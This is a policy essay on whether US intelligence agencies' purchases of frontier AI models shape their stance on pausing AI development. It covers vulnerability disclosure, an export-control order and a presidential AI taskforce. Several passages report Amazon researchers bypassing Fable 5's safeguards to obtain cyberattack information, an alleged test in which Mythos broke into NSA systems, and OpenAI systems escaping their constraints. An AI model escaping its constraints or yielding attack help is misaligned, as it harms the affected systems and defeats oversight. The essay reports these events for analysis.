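Many of the foreign networks that the NSA breaks into run the same software as the American ones it defends. Suppose the agency uses a model to find a flaw in a common operating system. It could keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a Chinese ministry, but American banks and AI companies would remain exposed. Telling the maker would lead to a repair that protects the banks and AI companies, but also the ministry. IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* reports that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, routinely "stockpile" some zero-days, which are flaws that the maker does not know about.

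The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is meant to stop one agency from making this choice alone. In 2017, the White House published a charter for the process, which had been classified. Federal agencies must follow it, and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, oversees the decisions, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

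A simple calculation shows what the officials have to weigh. Let v be the value of the intelligence that a secret flaw yields each month, q the chance that a hostile hacker finds the same flaw that month, and H the harm if one does. Keeping the flaw for another month is right only if:

v > qH

If v is 2, H is 50 and q is 1 per cent, the expected harm is 0.5 and the country gains by keeping the flaw secret. If q rises to 10 per cent, the expected harm is 5 and the agency should report the flaw. An agency that counted only 30 per cent of the harm would put it at 1.5 and still keep the flaw secret. Reporting is better for the country once q passes 4 per cent, but this agency would wait until q passed about 13 per cent.

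AI probably raises the chance that someone else will find the same flaw, because a flaw that one model finds is easier for another to find. In 2026 the company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Wiz, another company, independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity experts told the administration in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at this work. A flaw that the NSA found with Mythos in spring might therefore no longer be secret by autumn.

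Some evidence points the other way. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise in 2026 up to late July, even though the number of known flaws was on course to double. Defenders seem to have made most of the discoveries so far. Google's own staff had reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company fixed in one update to its Chrome browser.

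There may be too many flaws for the process to handle. Through most of 2025, AI had found flaws only in the single or double digits, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 alone found more than 500 early in 2026, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. If the NSA's models found 3,000 in a year and officials discussed each for 20 minutes, the meetings would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Officials could set many aside. Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*). But an intelligence agency wants to keep the flaws that let it into a system, and those need the longest discussion.

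No public record shows how the Vulnerabilities Equities Process has handled any flaw found by AI. Outsiders may learn of a flaw that the government reports to the product's maker, because the maker repairs it. But a list of repairs could not show whether the process was working, because it would omit the flaws that the government keeps secret.

In July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, under the June executive order. Developers and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily send it reports. The clearinghouse checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes the findings on through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. The law firm Steptoe, in *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*,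 lists the NSA's director among Gold Eagle's members, but Horizon says the agency is only consulted.

Gold Eagle is meant to get flaws repaired, but it holds descriptions of them before the repairs are ready. Tyler Fordham of the security firm Dark Wolf warned that such a database would tempt foreign state hackers (TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*). American hackers could use it too, and it is unclear from the public descriptions whether the NSA may exploit a reported flaw before the maker has fixed it. Companies may hesitate to report flaws without a clear answer. But The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that Anthropic agreed to join, just after the government had forced it to disable its newest models.

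OpenAI's plan for handling serious flaws raises the same question. Under the plan, the people responsible for the software confirm a flaw, prepare a repair and give affected organisations a head start, then involve the government before the repair is public. OpenAI and its partners told CISA, the national cyber director's office and the White House's Super Intelligence Force about the PHP flaws. There is no evidence that anyone in the government exploited the flaws. But OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and it gave details to the Super Intelligence Force, which the director of national intelligence leads.

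A developer's best assurance is Walter's statement in 2024 that the NSA's centre for working with companies, which includes the AI Security Center, has no role in offensive operations. If that separation holds, a company can report a weakness to the centre without giving the NSA's hackers something to exploit, but outsiders cannot verify it.

The agencies and the developers therefore have nearly the same interest in protecting the developers' own secrets. The NSA gains nothing if China steals Claude's weights, and it would have reason to help prevent the theft even if it had never bought the model. Their interests diverge over the ordinary software that developers use along with everyone else, including the people the NSA spies on. Buying a model narrows that gap a little, because the agency then has one more system of its own to protect. But when a developer gives software makers a model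 that finds flaws in their products, each repair may also close a hole that the NSA was using.

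## Whether buying works against slowing AI down

A software flaw is useful to the NSA's hackers only until someone repairs it. If the agency uses frontier models to find new flaws, it has a reason to want each new model early and to dislike a pause in training them. But rivalry with China and the president's policy also push intelligence officials to oppose slowing AI down, so their opposition may have little to do with what their agencies buy.

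### What a new model is worth to the NSA

The main public evidence of this interest is the Financial Times report that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with Anthropic engineers on site. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran, though TechSpot attributes the remark to only one person. The remark describes what the model could do and does not establish that the NSA has broken into any network with it. The engineers may be helping with live operations, or only adapting the model and setting it up. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) describes a tension between Anthropic's safety reasons for restricting the model and its willingness to place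 staff at a spy agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* suggests that Anthropic probably sees no conflict, since its demands to the Pentagon were about protecting American citizens.

On the defensive side, CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* says the NSA is believed to have searched for flaws in the Microsoft software that much of the government uses. Foreign governments use Microsoft's software too, so any flaws it found could also help it attack them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the magazine that the NSA's reported exemption from the Pentagon's ban suggests intelligence officials value the model highly. He was relying on press reports, and the shortage of newer chips gave the agency another reason to keep Mythos.

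An example shows why early access matters so much for hacking. Suppose the NSA uses a new model to find 100 flaws that it can exploit. If software makers have the same model, they repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. If they don't, they repair only a twentieth. When makers repair a share r each month, the number left after n months is:

100 × (1 − r)ⁿ

| | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
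|---|---|---|
| Makers have the model (r = 20%) | 26 | 7 |
| Makers do not have it (r = 5%) | 74 | 54 |

A delay in public release therefore helps an agency that keeps its own access, because the software flaws it uses go unrepaired for longer. A pause in development has the opposite effect if the current model is already on sale. Software makers keep repairing the flaws that model can find, and the NSA has no newer model to find more. This would hurt the NSA's hackers but help the public and the NSA staff who defend American military networks. People at the NSA who use the same model could therefore disagree about a pause.

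Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, expressed the wish for early access most directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that he said the intelligence community needed the frontier "on a timeline that matches the threat". He was by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and was discussing the chip shortage behind the agencies' $9 billion request, not a pause. A timeline that matches the threat also depends on what rivals do, so it could be slower if China slowed down.

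### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

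The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials that prompts had led the model to produce information useful for cyberattacks (IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*). A source suggested to Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

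Officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). That worry would explain a ban on foreign users better than Amazon's discovery does, because an American criminal could also get past the safeguards.

Anthropic objected that the discovery was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The company was defending its own product, but it named the models, so other researchers could check its results. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that applying the same standard to every company would in effect halt all new releases.

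Parts of the NSA were among the users who lost access. One of DiMolfetta's two sources said the agency might still have earlier versions under previous arrangements. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came from Project Glasswing.

The order did not forbid American intelligence officers to use the model, but some NSA staff lost access to it in June. At least some of them probably relied on a service that Anthropic ran, since the company says it cannot control its models on classified networks. An agency that keeps its own access, as in the earlier delay example, loses almost nothing when a company holds a model back from the public. But the NSA staff who lost access had a reason to want the order changed.

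### Why the government lifted the order

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that the group included more than 100 organisations, many of them members of Glasswing (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, Reuters, 2026). *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) says the group included government agencies but does not name the NSA. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

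By then Anthropic had changed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

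Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of later models and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

While the order was in force, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable could return to general release (Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). His statement is useful evidence because it came before this outcome, and officials can easily invent a reason for a decision after the fact.

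Other customers were pressing for the same result. Technology leaders, including Google, wrote to the administration asking it to end the ban. They said the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created uncertainty in the market, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports.

The NSA's needs may also have influenced the decision. Lutnick said that the work on Fable 5 was meant to "ensure alignment across the US Government" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), which could include a spy agency's wishes. Neither he nor Anthropic gave the NSA's needs as a reason, though neither would be likely to advertise them. The new safeguards, the promises and the complaints from industry are enough to explain the decision. The timing isn't evidence of the NSA's influence, because the same dates would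 fit the needs of a bank or a software company that lost Mythos 5.

An urgent need at the NSA should also have led to a quick exemption. Its staff are Americans, so restoring their access would not have exposed the model to the foreign users the order was about. Yet the June approval that included government agencies came two weeks after the ban. Officials may have seen no need to hurry if the NSA could still use earlier versions of Mythos.

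*Anthropic's Claude Mythos Allegedly Breaches NSA Systems* instead claims that a key trigger for the order was a test on 11 June in which Mythos broke into the NSA's classified systems. Senator Warner described such a test at a hearing that day, so the report may have confused the hearing with the test. The claim also conflicts with Anthropic's account that Amazon's work on Fable 5 triggered the order. If the claim were true, the NSA's use of a model would have led to a restriction on release, the opposite of what the critics fear.

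In the same month, the administration restrained a second company, OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". According to Reuters, the administration took an aggressive approach to both companies partly because it was concerned that Chinese and Russian military intelligence might misuse such models. Rivalry with China can therefore favour restraint on release, since a government may want to keep a model away from foreign users even if it wants its own agencies to have it.

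These two restrictions show that a government whose spy agencies buy AI will sometimes delay a release, even when the delay inconveniences one of those agencies. A pause in development would go much further than either restriction, since both lasted weeks and neither stopped the companies from training their next models.

### The intelligence director's view of a pause

In September 2026, as leaders of AI companies warned about the speed of development, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton rejected a pause. He told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue" and that other countries were still developing it. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

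Clayton leads the intelligence community and oversees its main budget, the National Intelligence Program. He had taken office only on 3 August, after working as a corporate lawyer, head of the Securities and Exchange Commission and chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had also helped set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, but had never worked in the technology industry. He would have to rely on others for technical advice about AI, and some of the most experienced people available to him work for agencies that use the models.

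On 4 October President Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead the new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump told the force to keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do, so the report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had let the NSA keep using Anthropic's model (Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*).

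Trump named three other members. Emil Michael had negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office. Two of the four members, Clayton and Michael, therefore come from institutions that buy frontier models for secret work. People who want separate bodies to handle purchasing and safety would object, although Clayton oversees the agencies' spending and does not choose the models himself.

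Clayton argues that moving fast on AI is safer. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). He said that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. For example, if China will build a model that can break into American power stations no matter what the United States does, an American company that builds one earlier can help the power stations fix their flaws before China's model is ready.

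The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the American model itself. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints several times in 2026, starting with the July breach of Hugging Face. None of this required an adversary to steal or misuse a model. The leading country will meet such failures first and won't be able to learn from anyone else's experience. A lead can still help if the leading companies use some of it to slow down and make their next model safer, but a government that treats any loss of the lead as a danger will find it hard to let them.

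### What the White House accord asks of companies

The Super Intelligence Force also has to put into practice a voluntary accord that the leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal and external reviews of their work. On 3 December members of the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates, according to CNA (2026):

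- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for introducing internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An intelligence agency would want this as a customer. If the NSA used a model to study a foreign network and the model entered another one, it could expose the whole operation. Support for these controls from a body led by the intelligence director therefore does not show whether the agencies would accept a limit that went against their own interests.

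None of the published milestones requires a company to delay a model. A company could hire its auditor in December, receive an alarming report in March and keep training the model. The reviews could still make a delay more likely, because directors who have read such a report would find it harder to defend continuing.

The companies and officials also discussed cryptography, the codes that protect bank payments and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but it shows how an agency's interests could affect a judgment about safety. The NSA protects American codes and also gains when it can read other people's. If it helped write the assessment, outsiders would want to know which of its staff did so. CNA's report does not identify who made the assessment.

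### China, the president or the purchases

Clayton might have opposed a pause even if no American agency had ever bought a frontier model. Trump has resisted tighter rules, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had insisted the new force keep America first. A director of national intelligence works for the president and could hardly go on television to campaign for a pause against the president's wishes.

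Trump's policy may also be causing the purchases. In his June memorandum on national security, Trump told the agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. If the same policy leads officials both to buy models and to oppose a pause, the two will occur together even if neither affects the other.

A simple calculation shows how little Clayton's statement adds. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that purchases influence what an intelligence chief says about a pause and that they don't. If they do, the chance that a chief serving this president would oppose a pause is 95 per cent. If they don't, it is still 90 per cent, because of China and the president. Once Clayton has opposed a pause, the probability that purchases matter is:

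(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51.4%

The person has learned almost nothing, because nearly everyone in Clayton's position would have said the same.

Sacks offers a partial comparison with Clayton. He advises the same president and faces the same Chinese competition, but he does not run an agency that buys models. KUNR reports that he has backed the AI leaders' warnings and the idea of slowing down, and told them in September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This suggests that neither the president's policy nor fear of China forces everyone in Trump's circle to oppose slowing down. But Sacks was telling companies that they were free to slow down on their own, while Clayton was rejecting a pause as a national strategy, and the same person could hold both views. Sacks also advises from outside the cabinet, where it is easier to disagree with the president.

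The purchases could still make the agencies' opposition to a pause stronger and better informed, even though they did not create it. Rivalry with China makes a new model valuable to the agencies, and a purchase gives particular people something to lose. An NSA hacker who has used Mythos every day knows which operations would suffer without its successor and can describe them to the director. An official who had only read about such models would have a vaguer objection.

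### What would tell the explanations apart

Officials' answers would be more revealing in cases where the three explanations predict different things.

| Case | If purchases drive the opposition | If rivalry with China drives it | If the president's policy drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause that also binds China, with reliable checks | Agencies still object | Most objections end | Depends on the president |
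| A president who favours a pause by American companies alone | Agencies object in private | Agencies object in private | Objections end |
| Two offices that do similar work on China, only one of which uses frontier models | The office that uses them objects more | Both object equally | Both object equally |

Officials' response to a pause that also binds China would be especially informative. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that they would oppose it if purchases influence them, and only a 15 per cent chance if purchases don't. If we again start from even odds, their opposition would raise the probability that purchases influence them to 80 per cent. However, officials might sincerely doubt that anyone could verify such a pause. The intelligence agencies would do much of the work of detecting Chinese cheating, so the people judging whether the checks were good enough would also be waiting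 for the next model.

Comparing two offices avoids this problem because it needs no agreement with China. For instance, one counterintelligence team that tracks Chinese spies might have little use for a model that finds software flaws, while another team doing similar work relies on one. Someone could also compare an office's advice before and after it received a frontier model. The new chips will make this possible, as long as the president's policy does not change at the same time.

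The best evidence about the June order would be any messages between the NSA and the Commerce Department. If the NSA asked only for its own access back, it wanted the model but did not oppose limits on other people's access. If it asked Commerce to lift the order for everyone, its needs as a customer may have worked against a restriction on release. But it might also have wanted to help American companies defend themselves, as the technology leaders did, so its stated reasons would matter too.

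Nearly all of this material would be secret. The congressional intelligence committees could ask for it, including any advice on a pause that the agencies sent to Clayton. The public will see the force's report only if the White House releases it. If the report rejected even a pause that China had joined and inspectors could check, it would be hard to attribute that to rivalry with China, though the president's wishes might still explain it.
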